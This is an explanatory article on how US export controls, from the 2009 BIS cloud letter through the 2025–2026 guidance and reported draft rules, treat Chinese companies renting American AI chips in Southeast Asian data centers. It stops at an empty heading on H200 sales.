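# How the Trump administration handled Chinese AI training in third-country data centers

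## How Chinese companies train AI on American chips abroad, and what the law said in January 2025

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of its most powerful AI chips to China, mainly to keep them from serving China's military. The restrictions are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. They govern where a chip may go and who may receive it. When the second Trump administration took office in January 2025, the restrictions put almost no limit on who could use a chip remotely once it had reached a lawful owner.

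Chinese companies that cannot buy the best chips from Nvidia, the leading American designer, have rented time on them in third-country data centers, meaning those in neither the United States nor China. Most of the reported cases are in Southeast Asia. Over the two years after January 2025, the Trump administration responded with guidance, then with plans and reported drafts, and in November 2026 with a binding rule that BIS (2026) presented as a measure against "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries".

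### How a rented chip trains a Chinese model

A server maker builds Nvidia chips into servers, then sells and ships them to an operator in, say, Malaysia. That shipment is an export, or a "reexport" if the servers come from another foreign country such as Taiwan, and the EAR can apply to either. The operator then leases the servers' computing power to a Chinese company, a business that the industry calls infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The company's engineers load their data and training program onto the servers. Training produces a file of numbers, the model's parameters or "weights", which the engineers copy and take back to China. The chips stay in Malaysia with the same owner throughout.

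*Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs by Flying Suitcases* (Huang and Lin, Wall Street Journal, 2025) describes one such job. In early March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video, which their company sent by plane because uploading them could have taken months. The company had spent more than eight weeks preparing the data in China because big changes would be hard once the drives had left. It had rented about 300 servers at the Malaysian data center (some 2,400 chips, if each server had the standard eight). The engineers returned with a few hundred gigabytes of data, including the model's parameters.

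The company first used the same data center in July 2024 through a Singaporean subsidiary. Late that year, Nvidia and its vendors began auditing the end users of their chips more strictly, and the data center asked the customer to come back as a Malaysian company. The customer registered one in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as parent. The renters thought it worth hiding their identity even where renting was lawful.

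Huang and Lin relied on people involved in the planning and on a corporate registry document, which is decent evidence for a single case. But they named neither the Chinese company nor the data center, so outsiders cannot check the story or connect it to a model. Malaysia was still checking the reports a week later, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports that the country is being used* (2025).

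### Smuggling, buying and renting

News coverage often confuses renting chips abroad with two other practices. A Chinese company that rents can use the chips but doesn't own them, and they stay outside China. In smuggling, which export-control officials call diversion, someone buys servers in a third country, lies about where they are going and ships them to China. In February 2025, Huang and Lin noted, Singaporean authorities accused three people of lying about the final destination of Nvidia servers worth millions of dollars. When a Chinese company buys through a foreign subsidiary, the chips stay outside China but belong to a company it controls.

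The law treated these very differently in January 2025. Smuggling was a violation, a sale to a subsidiary needed a license that BIS would normally refuse, and renting for commercial purposes needed no license at all. A headline that swaps one word for another therefore changes the legal question. Tom's Hardware, in *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives*, used "smuggling" for a trip on which the engineers carried only their own data. (It also took the 80 terabytes to be the contents of each drive, and arrived at 4.8 petabytes.)

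In March 2026, Engadget's *ByteDance will reportedly buy NVIDIA's latest AI chips* likewise described a bigger deal as a purchase by ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok. The Wall Street Journal had reported that ByteDance was working with a Southeast Asian firm, Aolani Cloud, to install about 500 Nvidia systems in Malaysia, containing roughly 36,000 B200 chips in total. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* made clear that Aolani, not ByteDance, would own and operate the cluster. Nvidia's position was that ByteDance could legally use the cluster provided that whoever built it had complied with export controls.

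Still, the ByteDance plan blurs the distinction between renting chips and owning them, because when an operator orders a whole cluster for one tenant, the tenant gets most of what an owner would get. The regulations in force in January 2025 applied according to who received the chips, so the deciding fact was that Aolani, rather than ByteDance, was the buyer.

### How much renting there is

The best-known report on the practice came from the Financial Times in November 2025 and also ran in The Irish Times as *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). Two people with direct knowledge told the Financial Times that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in data centers across Southeast Asia. They said the practice had grown steadily since April 2025, when the administration restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the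 Chinese market. Chinese companies usually leased data centers owned and run by non-Chinese companies.

DeepSeek, which had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the bans took effect, trained its models in China rather than abroad. Companies may not take private data out of the country, so firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance have to work in China when they tailor a model to a Chinese client's records. Chinese firms were also increasingly using domestic chips for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. They therefore seem to rent chips offshore specifically to train large new models.

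Two anonymous sources are thin support for a claim about two of China's largest technology companies, neither of which responded to the paper. But the claim fits with other reporting. Huang and Lin described how a Beijing firm took over a lease on 200 AI servers in Malaysia, which the data center had meant for an American cloud company. Chinese developers have since negotiated to rent systems built on Rubin, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell, in Southeast Asia and the Middle East, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud*. The drawbacks of renting, according to the same article, are that tenants share capacity with others and have to wait on the operator's schedule.

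Dollar figures can overstate how much American hardware Chinese companies use abroad. The Standard, in *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports*, put the hardware for the Aolani cluster at more than $2.5 billion, but Aolani said it was then operating only about $100 million worth, so nearly all of the cluster was still planned. Malaysia imported $3.4 billion of AI chips and other processors from Taiwan in March and April 2025, more than in all of 2024, but its data centers serve Western customers as well as Chinese ones, and customs records do not show who the tenants are.

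There is no reliable total for the computing power Chinese companies use abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to computing power equal to 2.8 million H100s (the Nvidia chip that analysts commonly use as a unit), with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That would be about an eighth of the world's supply. Most of it comes from Chinese chipmakers and remote cloud access, which the headline figure combines. A companion ChinaTalk piece with the same title started from demand and reached nearly the same figure, but acknowledges that the two estimates might be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. The research group Epoch AI excludes rented offshore computing from its China totals, as *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* explains. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives only rough upper and lower bounds, because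 cloud providers publish no figure.

The reporting makes it very likely that large Chinese companies train models on rented American chips abroad, and that the practice grew during 2025. It is not enough to establish how much training they do this way or whether a given lease broke a rule. Whether a lease broke a rule depends on the contracts and on what each seller knew, and the chips usually pass through several intermediaries between Nvidia and the Chinese user.

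### Why renting was not an export

Export controls apply to the movement of items. A company asked BIS whether this included cloud computing. In January 2009, BIS (2009) replied that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR", because the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. As a result, the provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality and did not become the exporter of data the customer produced on its machines.

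BIS made exceptions, though none covered a customer training a chatbot. A provider that sent its customer controlled software or nonpublic technical instructions could be exporting them. US persons also still needed a license for services they knew would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a provider could not avoid the requirement by deliberately ignoring how its service would be used.

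Lawyers usually cite this letter alongside BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), which addresses a narrower question about people abroad who run an application on an American server without downloading it. BIS restated its 2009 position and concluded by the same reasoning that no software is exported. Together, the two letters were the basis for a common understanding, which the law firm Wiley describes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), that before November 2026 export controls did not bar a data center from giving remote access to users in places where shipping the same chip would need a license.

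The 2009 letter was a modest foundation for a trade worth billions. A division director wrote it in reply to one company's facts, and it ended with a warning that different facts might bring different obligations. BIS could have revisited it at any time. It came close in October 2023, when it asked the public in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) what further regulation might be warranted for customers who develop large AI models at an IaaS provider, and whether providers could tell that a customer was doing so. Thea Kendler, who ran export controls in the Biden administration, told Huang and Lin that remote access was "something we were consistently concerned about". The administration left office without a general rule on remote access.

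### Why buying through a subsidiary already needed a license

The October 2023 rules did deal with ownership. They required a license to sell advanced AI chips to any company headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent (the company at the top of the ownership chain) was headquartered in one of those places. China is on the EAR's list of embargoed countries, Country Group D:5. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) states that the purpose was to stop firms in those countries from getting chips "through their foreign subsidiaries and branches". BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) dates the requirement to November 17, 2023.

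Under § 744.23(a)(3) of the EAR, the requirement applied when the seller had knowledge that the chips were "for an entity" of this kind, and BIS would review applications for data center chips with a presumption of denial. The one example in the text is a Chinese cloud provider operating abroad, which holds the chips itself. That example and the 2009 letter both suggest that chips are "for" the company that holds them, though one could argue that a cluster built to ByteDance's order is "for" ByteDance whoever owns it.

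If the buyer had no Chinese parent company, whether the sale needed a license depended on the destination. Since 2023, advanced chips had needed a license for several groups of countries besides China, but Malaysia was in none of them, so a Malaysian-owned company could buy as many H100s as Nvidia would sell it.

### What the AI Diffusion Rule would have added

One week before the change of administration, BIS issued *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It was an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately, with public comment afterwards, but exporters did not have to comply with most of it until May 15, 2025. Two days before that date, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

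The rule would have required a license to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, then relaxed that requirement by country. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) sets out the tiers. Companies from 18 allies and partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could receive chips in those countries under a broad exception. The presumption of denial stayed in place for China and the other embargoed countries. Every other country, including Malaysia, got an allocation of 790 million units of total processing performance for 2025 through 2027. BIS would presume approval up to that amount and deny licenses beyond it. A government could double its country's allocation by giving the United States assurances.

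Total processing performance (TPP), the EAR's measure of chip power, is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Under the same rule, a single buyer outside the embargoed countries could receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, which the White House equated to roughly 1,700 advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). That is about 15,800 TPP per chip, so a country's allocation came to about 50,000 chips of the H100's class over three years. A B200 counts for more than two H100s, so the cluster planned for ByteDance would have exceeded Malaysia's whole allocation.

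Big operators could also ask BIS to approve them as "validated end users", whose chips would not count against a country's allocation, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Approved companies from the allied countries could place no more than 25 percent of their AI computing power outside those countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside the group. Other approved companies would get a fixed allowance for each country, rising to the equivalent of 320,000 advanced chips by the end of 2027. Companies with a Chinese parent could not apply.

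The rule directly restricted chip rentals only for frontier models, according to King & Spalding's summary, so the Financial Times went too far in describing it as designed to close the rental loophole. Validated operators could not, without permission, train a closed model (one whose weights its developer keeps private) on more than 10^26 operations for a customer from outside the allied countries. The rule also required a license to export the weights of such models, including weights produced abroad on American-designed chips, so it could have applied when the largest models were sent back to China. For smaller models, it worked mainly by making chips scarce. Kendler told Huang and Lin that overseas buyers would also have had to agree to national-security conditions on how they used the chips, which could have included a bar on access by Chinese companies.

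### An example: 1,000 chips in Johor

Suppose a Malaysian-owned operator in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, rents 1,000 Nvidia H100s to a company headquartered in Hangzhou. The Hangzhou company uses them for ordinary commercial training, with no military or intelligence purpose.

Every step of this was lawful in January 2025. The operator could import the chips without a license because neither its location in Malaysia nor its ownership triggered a license requirement. The lease was a service that the EAR did not cover, and the operator had no duty to ask where its customer came from. No export control in force covered the model weights that the customer took home.

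Complying with the AI Diffusion Rule would have changed little for a deal of this size. A thousand H100s total about 15.8 million TPP, which is within the amount one buyer could receive each year without a license. Running at 40 percent of their rated 16-bit speed, they would need about eight years to reach 10^26 operations. If the Hangzhou company had instead bought the same chips through a subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur, the seller would have needed a license, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial.

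## What Commerce Department guidance said in May 2025 and May 2026

On May 13, 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and issue a replacement "in the future", without setting a date. BIS said in a press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), that the rule would have stifled American innovation with burdensome new requirements and hurt relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to a second tier.

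Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. He called the Biden administration's AI policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said the administration would pursue an AI strategy with trusted countries while "keeping the technology out of the hands of our adversaries". He did not say how the strategy would apply to Chinese companies renting American chips in trusted countries.

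A press release cannot repeal a regulation, so the rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. The Commerce Department acknowledged this to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, and said it had only begun to rescind the rule. In a legal decision of May 12, 2026, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), GAO treated the rule as still legally in effect. It also concluded that the non-enforcement announcement was itself a rule, which BIS had to submit to Congress before it could take effect. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) write in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that the practical impact was probably small because GAO cannot force BIS to enforce anything. A year after the announcement, BIS had published neither the formal rescission nor the replacement rule.

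### The policy statement on training AI models

BIS published three guidance documents with the announcement. One warned companies against using Huawei's Ascend chips. The other two concerned American chips, and BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) dealt directly with data centers that train models for Chinese customers. BIS presented it as an update to earlier advisory opinions, but did not name them or withdraw its 2009 position that providing computing power is not an export. It listed three situations in which someone might need a license:

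- A company supplies advanced AI chips to anyone, such as a foreign IaaS provider, knowing that the provider will use them to train AI models for a party headquartered in China or another Country Group D:5 country.
- The use or user of chips that an IaaS provider already holds changes, and someone knows that the new user will train models for such a party. The EAR counts this as an in-country transfer even if the chips never move.
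- A US person (a category that includes American citizens and companies) provides support or performs a service or job, knowing that it may assist the training of models for such a party.

All of this applies only when there is knowledge that the model will serve a weapons of mass destruction (WMD) or military-intelligence purpose, a condition BIS stated once, just above the list. Knowing that the customer is Chinese is not enough. The statement therefore does not clearly cover a Chinese company that trains a chatbot or a shopping assistant, even on thousands of rented chips.

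The condition is easy to miss because the listed items do not repeat it. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) includes it when describing the policy statement but omits it from the closing outlook, which reads as if training for a Chinese party were enough to justify enforcement. The press release also made the statement sound broader than it was by referring to a warning about "training and inference", when the statement covers only training.

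The condition is hard to apply to general-purpose models, since a model trained for commercial use might later be useful to an intelligence agency. The definition of "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and Hughes Hubbard (2025) expected BIS to rely on that part of the definition in future enforcement. But BIS wrote only that access to chips for training "has the potential to enable" WMD and military-intelligence uses. In its guidance on Huawei's chips, issued the same day, BIS claimed a "high probability" that their production had required a license. It made no such claim about Chinese AI training, so a seller could reasonably conclude that the policy statement alone did not give it "knowledge" about an ordinary commercial customer.

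BIS also warned that it could put a foreign company on the Entity List, its list of foreign parties that need a license to receive American goods, if the company trained models on behalf of a Chinese party and those models "could support" the prohibited uses. BIS could do this without proving knowledge, even if the company had broken no rule. A data center operator that depends on Nvidia chips would have good reason to take this seriously. BIS did not say how it would decide which commercial models "could support" a military-intelligence use.

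### Warning signs for chip sellers

The companion document, BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), is mainly about smuggling. It lists 11 "red flags" that should make a seller look harder at a transaction. Several describe a typical front company, such as one with a residential address or almost no online presence. The last is about renting and applies when an IaaS provider "does not or cannot affirm" that its users are not headquartered in China.

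BIS also advised sellers to check whether a data center could run more than 10 megawatts of servers containing advanced chips. Data centers of that size "merit additional scrutiny" because they could give Chinese customers access to a large number of chips. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so 10 megawatts can power nearly 8,000 H100s.

Some of the suggested paperwork went further than the license requirement. BIS proposed that sellers ask an IaaS provider to attest that it was not providing advanced chips for training AI models on behalf of parties headquartered in China. The attestation has no exception for commercial training. A provider's refusal to sign "may be a red flag", so a provider with a lawful Chinese tenant would have to turn the tenant away or give the seller a reason for suspicion.

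### The Johor operator under the 2025 guidance

The Malaysian-owned operator in Johor that rents 1,000 H100s to a Hangzhou company would still not have needed a license. Its server supplier might now ask where the operator's users are headquartered, and a truthful answer would raise BIS's last red flag. The supplier would then have to inquire further, and it could legally ship the servers if it learned that the Hangzhou company was doing ordinary commercial training with no military or intelligence purpose.

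The 1,000 chips would draw only about 1.3 megawatts, but BIS's threshold applies to the capacity of the whole data center, so a large facility would attract scrutiny even with a tenant this small. If the supplier instead learned that the model was for a Chinese military-intelligence agency, it would need a license to ship the servers. An American engineer who knew the model's purpose and helped train it would also need a license.

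The supplier might refuse the order to avoid the risk, and the operator would have a reason to prefer tenants that do not look Chinese. The red flag about IaaS providers mentions users "headquartered" in China but not users whose ultimate parent is there, although BIS used both tests in its red flag about the seller's own customers. If the Hangzhou company rented through a subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur, the operator could argue that its user was Malaysian. Huang and Lin's account of a Chinese customer that returned to its data center as a Malaysian company shows that such arrangements were in use before BIS wrote the guidance.

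The guidance did not stop large rentals. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, cites a $1.2 billion deal in December 2025 that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, was using about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. In May 2026, Tan called such rentals "perfectly legal" and noted that BIS could restrict them by attaching conditions to chip export licenses but had not done so. In countries such as Malaysia, there was usually no license to attach conditions to, because BIS was not enforcing a license requirement for most buyers.

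### How the subsidiary requirement came into doubt

In May 2026, a dispute broke out over whether the 2025 announcement had also allowed Chinese companies to buy chips through their foreign subsidiaries. The license requirement based on a buyer's ultimate parent dated from 2023, before the AI Diffusion Rule, but that rule had moved the requirement within the EAR.

The 2023 license requirement was in § 744.23(a)(3) and covered both the more powerful chips (".a" items in the EAR) and less powerful ones (".b" items). In January 2025, BIS used the AI Diffusion Rule to move the ".a" items into § 742.6 as part of a new worldwide license requirement. When BIS then told its staff not to enforce the rule, no other text required a license to sell the more powerful chips to a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia. Taken literally, the order had the absurd result that the subsidiary would need a license for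 the less powerful chips but not for the more powerful ones.

"The floodgates have quietly opened", an anonymous paper dated May 29, 2026, argued that this gap existed. The paper spread quickly through Washington. On Sunday, May 31, BIS published guidance answering questions about whether it still enforced the 2023 requirement for ".a" items. "The answer is yes", it wrote, wherever the buyer was located. The non-enforcement policy applied only to buyers that the 2023 requirement did not cover.

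On June 17, BIS confirmed in *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the guidance also covered servers containing the chips. This mattered because server makers had the most to gain from a gap in coverage. An Nvidia official told Freifeld and Potkin of Reuters that the company could not use such a gap because the Commerce Department had already imposed a license requirement on it by letter.

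### Whether the gap was real

Administration officials disagreed about whether shipping chips to Chinese subsidiaries had already required a license. Hawkins reports in *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips* that a BIS official told Bloomberg the gap had never existed and that anyone who had made such shipments without a license had broken the law. Consistent with that view, some companies had applied for licenses to ship Nvidia chips to Alibaba in Malaysia. But other officials and some export-control practitioners said privately that the requirement took effect only when BIS published its guidance.

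BIS has the better argument on the regulation itself. The requirement was in the EAR throughout, and the objection in the 2025 press release was specifically to "new requirements", which the parent-based test was not. The non-enforcement order is harder for BIS to explain. Kessler told staff not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, with no stated exception, and GAO described this as a "blanket non-enforcement policy" less than three weeks before the guidance came out. In 2026, BIS said it had declined to enforce only the rule's "new compliance requirements", which is narrower than the order it announced. A seller that shipped without a license probably broke the regulation as written but had a plausible reason to think BIS would not enforce it.

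The guidance also let "bona fide operators" of data centers keep using and servicing their chips "until further notice". The EAR generally prohibits using an item that one knows was exported illegally, and Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* reads the passage as suggesting that continued use would not break that prohibition. BIS seems at least to have thought that data centers might hold unlicensed chips. It also pointed companies to the procedure for disclosing their own violations, which Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* takes as a possible sign of greater attention to past shipments.

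Nobody has published good evidence of how many chips Chinese subsidiaries bought this way. Freifeld and Potkin reported that one chip industry source put the number in the hundreds of thousands, and Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, thought the purchases were "very likely at scale". A few days later, Hawkins found it unclear whether any such sales had taken place. *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, infers from the guidance that American firms had "illicitly" sold chips to Chinese subsidiaries. But a decision to spare existing data centers does not show that any particular sale happened. FDD also argues that the department had partly suspended the controls, which makes it harder to call the sales illicit.

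The anonymous paper claimed that BIS told a company in writing in spring 2026 that it needed no license for such sales. The paper offered no evidence, and the BIS official called the claim false. When asked whether BIS had confirmed the gap in any other written communication, the official said the agency was reviewing its records. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Kessler for any such letters or opinions (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She also argued that the non-enforcement policy had weakened a separate rule requiring chip manufacturers such as TSMC to vet their customers, a problem the May guidance did not address.

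### How Beijing and trade lawyers read it

China's Commerce Ministry treated the guidance as another hostile step. Its spokesperson, He Yongqian, accused the United States on June 4 of using national security as a pretext for export controls that harmed Chinese companies and destabilized the semiconductor supply chain, CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported. Trade lawyers mostly saw a clarification rather than a new restriction, according to Liu (2026), in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*

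The lawyers' reading fits BIS's account, but the requirement had become stricter in one respect. Unlike the 2023 text, § 742.6 has no knowledge condition, as Hogan Lovells points out, so a seller could be liable even if a buyer had hidden its ownership. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* describes the outcome as a return to the 2023 requirement, but BIS cited § 742.6 as the provision it was enforcing, which supports Hogan Lovells.

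The May 2026 guidance did not restrict renting chips. BIS did not mention remote access, IaaS or model training in it, and the license requirement it confirmed depends on who receives the chips. The Hangzhou company could therefore still rent its chips in Johor without a license, but it would need one to buy them through a subsidiary. Baker McKenzie referred operators taking on new clients to the May 2025 policy statement.

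### The legal weight of guidance

The 2025 documents were not regulations, but they could make it harder for a company to plead ignorance. WilmerHale argued that they "confer 'knowledge'" on exporters, and Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* described new standards for knowledge and due diligence. If a supplier ignored an operator's refusal to identify its users, and the chips were then used to train a model for a Chinese military-intelligence agency, BIS could use the published red flag as evidence that the supplier knew or deliberately avoided finding out. According to WilmerHale, a senior BIS official had recently said that the agency would seek larger penalties when companies missed red flags or failed to investigate.

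Knowledge has this effect only where the EAR already makes a license requirement depend on it. No provision that BIS was enforcing required a license to supply a Malaysian-owned operator just because its tenant was a Chinese company doing commercial training, so a supplier could know everything about the lease in Johor and still not need one. BIS could impose a license requirement on an individual company by letter, as it had with Nvidia, but it would have to amend the EAR to impose one on the whole industry.

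## Plans, reported drafts and officials' statements from July 2025 to November 2026

By July 2025, Commerce officials had drafted an amendment to the EAR that would have required licenses for AI chips going to Malaysia and Thailand. The draft is known only because people familiar with it described it to Bloomberg. Over the next sixteen months, the administration also published a plan, wrote at least one more draft and answered questions in Congress. None of this was binding on chip sellers or data center operators, but it gives some idea of what officials wanted and how far they agreed.

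### The draft rule on Malaysia and Thailand

In May 2025, as the administration prepared to drop the AI Diffusion Rule, Bloomberg Law's *Trump to Rescind Global Chip Curbs, Prep New AI Restrictions* cited an unnamed source who said officials intended to impose curbs on countries that had diverted chips to China, including Malaysia and Thailand. On July 4, Bloomberg Law's *US Plans AI Chip Curbs on Malaysia, Thailand Over China Concerns* (2025) described a draft rule meant to keep China from getting Nvidia's chips through intermediaries in the two countries. Its sources, also anonymous, warned that the rule could still change.

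Free Malaysia Today's *US to restrict AI chip shipments to Malaysia, Thailand* carried a long version of the Bloomberg story. Officials planned to formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule when they issued the new license requirement. Companies headquartered in the United States and a few dozen friendly countries could have kept shipping chips to Malaysia and Thailand without a license for a few months after the requirement was published. Other exemptions would have protected supply chains, because many chipmakers package their chips in Southeast Asia.

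The draft described by Bloomberg's sources was aimed at smuggling. The same article said American officials also worried about Chinese companies using foreign data centers remotely, but none of the reported provisions addressed that. The sources said the draft did not settle what security conditions would apply to American chips in overseas data centers.

The House China Select Committee's *America First AI Policy Letter*, sent to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on June 27, 2025, asked him to prohibit "physical or remote access by Chinese entities or nationals" to advanced AI data centers that use American technology.

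Even a rule aimed at smuggling could have affected renting, because BIS could have attached conditions to the licenses it required. Under the draft, the Malaysian-owned operator in Johor would have needed a license to import its 1,000 H100s, and BIS could have asked who would use them, though it is unknown whether BIS intended to.

BIS never issued the draft in that form. BIS included the license requirements for Malaysia and Thailand and the formal rescission in a wider rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which became law in November 2026.

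### Malaysia's permit requirement

On July 14, 2025, ten days after the Bloomberg story, Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) announced that all exports, transshipments and transits of high-performance American AI chips needed a permit, effective immediately. According to MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), the legal basis was a catch-all provision of the Strategic Trade Act 2010. The provision requires a company to notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping an unlisted item if the company knows or has reason to suspect that the item will be misused.

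MITI's announcement referred to all exports, but the provision behind it applies only where there is knowledge or suspicion. The ministry seems to have regarded the measure as a stopgap. According to The Star's *Miti imposes permit requirement on US-origin AI chip exports* (2025), the ministry said it would close regulatory gaps while Malaysia considered adding the chips to its list of strategic items. Global Trade Alert (2025), a database of trade measures, lists the directive as in force, with no revocation date.

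Unlike the American draft, this measure was binding, but it applies only to chips that leave Malaysia or pass through it. It responded to the American complaint about smuggling, since a smuggler who ships servers on to China without a permit now risks breaking Malaysian law as well as American law. Malaysia gave up no rental business, because the Johor operator's chips stay in the country and it can lease them to the Hangzhou company without a permit.

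### Chip location in the AI Action Plan

Later that July, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a list of recommended policies for federal agencies. The broad aim of its section on export enforcement is to deny foreign adversaries "access" to advanced computing power. Renting is a form of access, but the section's recommendations are about where chips are physically located.

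The White House recommended that the Commerce Department and two White House offices work with industry and "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features" on AI chips to ensure that the chips "are not in countries of concern". It also recommended that Commerce work with intelligence officials on enforcement worldwide. They would follow technical developments in AI computing so as not to miss any country through which chips might be diverted. Commerce could then expand end-use monitoring in countries with a high risk of diversion, giving priority to those where BIS has no export control officer. End-use monitoring means checking that buyers are using the chips as they said they would.

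The plan set no deadline for either recommendation, and the word "explore" commits the government to little. The promise to "plug loopholes" in a neighboring section concerns equipment for making chips. The White House also wanted to export American hardware and models to every country willing to join "America's AI alliance", which would put more American chips in foreign data centers.

Location verification could work by timing a signal, though the plan does not specify a method. For example, a trusted server in Singapore would send the chip a random number, and the chip would sign it with a secret key built into its hardware and send it back. The server would measure the delay. Nothing travels faster than light, so an answer within 2 milliseconds would mean the chip is at most 300 kilometers away, which is consistent with Johor. A chip in Hangzhou, about 3,700 kilometers from Singapore,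 would need at least about 24 milliseconds to answer. A smuggler could disconnect the chip, but the missing answer would be a reason to investigate.

This test gives the same result for a rented chip whoever the tenant is. The Hangzhou company's engineers send their data and instructions to Johor, over a network or in a suitcase, and the chip stays where its owner said it would be. An investigator needs contracts, payment records and ownership documents to identify the tenant. Even those can mislead if the customer has registered a local company, as the customer in Huang and Lin's account did.

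End-use monitoring that looks for diverted chips has a similar limit. An inspector in Johor could count the 1,000 chips and find them all. The inspector could also ask for the customer list, but an ordinary commercial lease to a Chinese company was lawful in July 2025, so finding one would not have revealed a violation. Intelligence agencies might have been able to identify who was behind a shell company, but the plan directed their help toward finding places "where chips are being diverted".

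### The March 2026 draft

Ten months after BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule and its worldwide license requirement, Commerce officials had drafted a new worldwide requirement. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (March 6, 2026), the draft would have required companies to seek American approval for virtually all exports of AI chips. It would have given the United States broad control over whether other countries could build AI data centers "and under what conditions". Bloomberg cautioned that the proposal could change substantially or that officials could shelve it.

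Like the AI Diffusion Rule, the draft would have required a BIS license for nearly every foreign data center, so BIS could have set terms about Chinese tenants. The published reporting suggests that by March some Commerce officials were willing to consider controls as broad as those the department had called burdensome the year before. It does not establish that the draft was an early version of the November 2026 rule.

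The worldwide approval requirement never became law. In November, BIS removed the AI Diffusion Rule's unenforced worldwide requirement from the EAR. At the same time, it extended destination-based license requirements to only five more countries and introduced its new control on remote access.

### What Lutnick told Congress

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick told lawmakers that the United States would let allies buy AI chips, provided that an approved American company ran the data center and the cloud service connected to it was also "an approved American operator." His testimony carries more weight than the drafts, which can reflect the views of a few staff members, because he speaks on the record for the department. Free Malaysia Today noted that Commerce had offered few other details about what would replace the AI Diffusion Rule.

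Taken literally, Lutnick's conditions would have been stricter than anything BIS had in force. The Johor operator could not have bought its chips, because it is Malaysian. An American company running the same data center could have bought them, but the conditions left open whether it could then rent them to the Hangzhou company. That would have depended on the terms of its approval. The conditions did make the operator responsible, and an operator knows far more about its tenants than a chip seller does.

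Some members of Congress took Lutnick's testimony as the outline of a coming policy. In July 2025, Alford wrote to Lutnick that his remarks to the Senate Appropriations Committee included "key elements of an AI diffusion framework" and pressed him for a stable export system (Alford, 2025, *Alford Letter to Secretary Lutnick re AI*). But BIS did not turn the two conditions into a rule that year, and the large rentals that Tan described went ahead without them.

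On April 23, 2026, Lutnick told House appropriators that new agents at BIS would pay for themselves through fines, and his department's budget request included 290 additional export enforcement positions, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). The stated goal was to enforce export controls and prevent the diversion of semiconductors to China and other adversaries.

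After BIS published its guidance on Chinese subsidiaries on May 31, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim called on Lutnick to testify about chips sent to Chinese companies' overseas units (Alper, 2026, *Sens. Warren and Kim blast Trump*).

### Sales of the H200 to China

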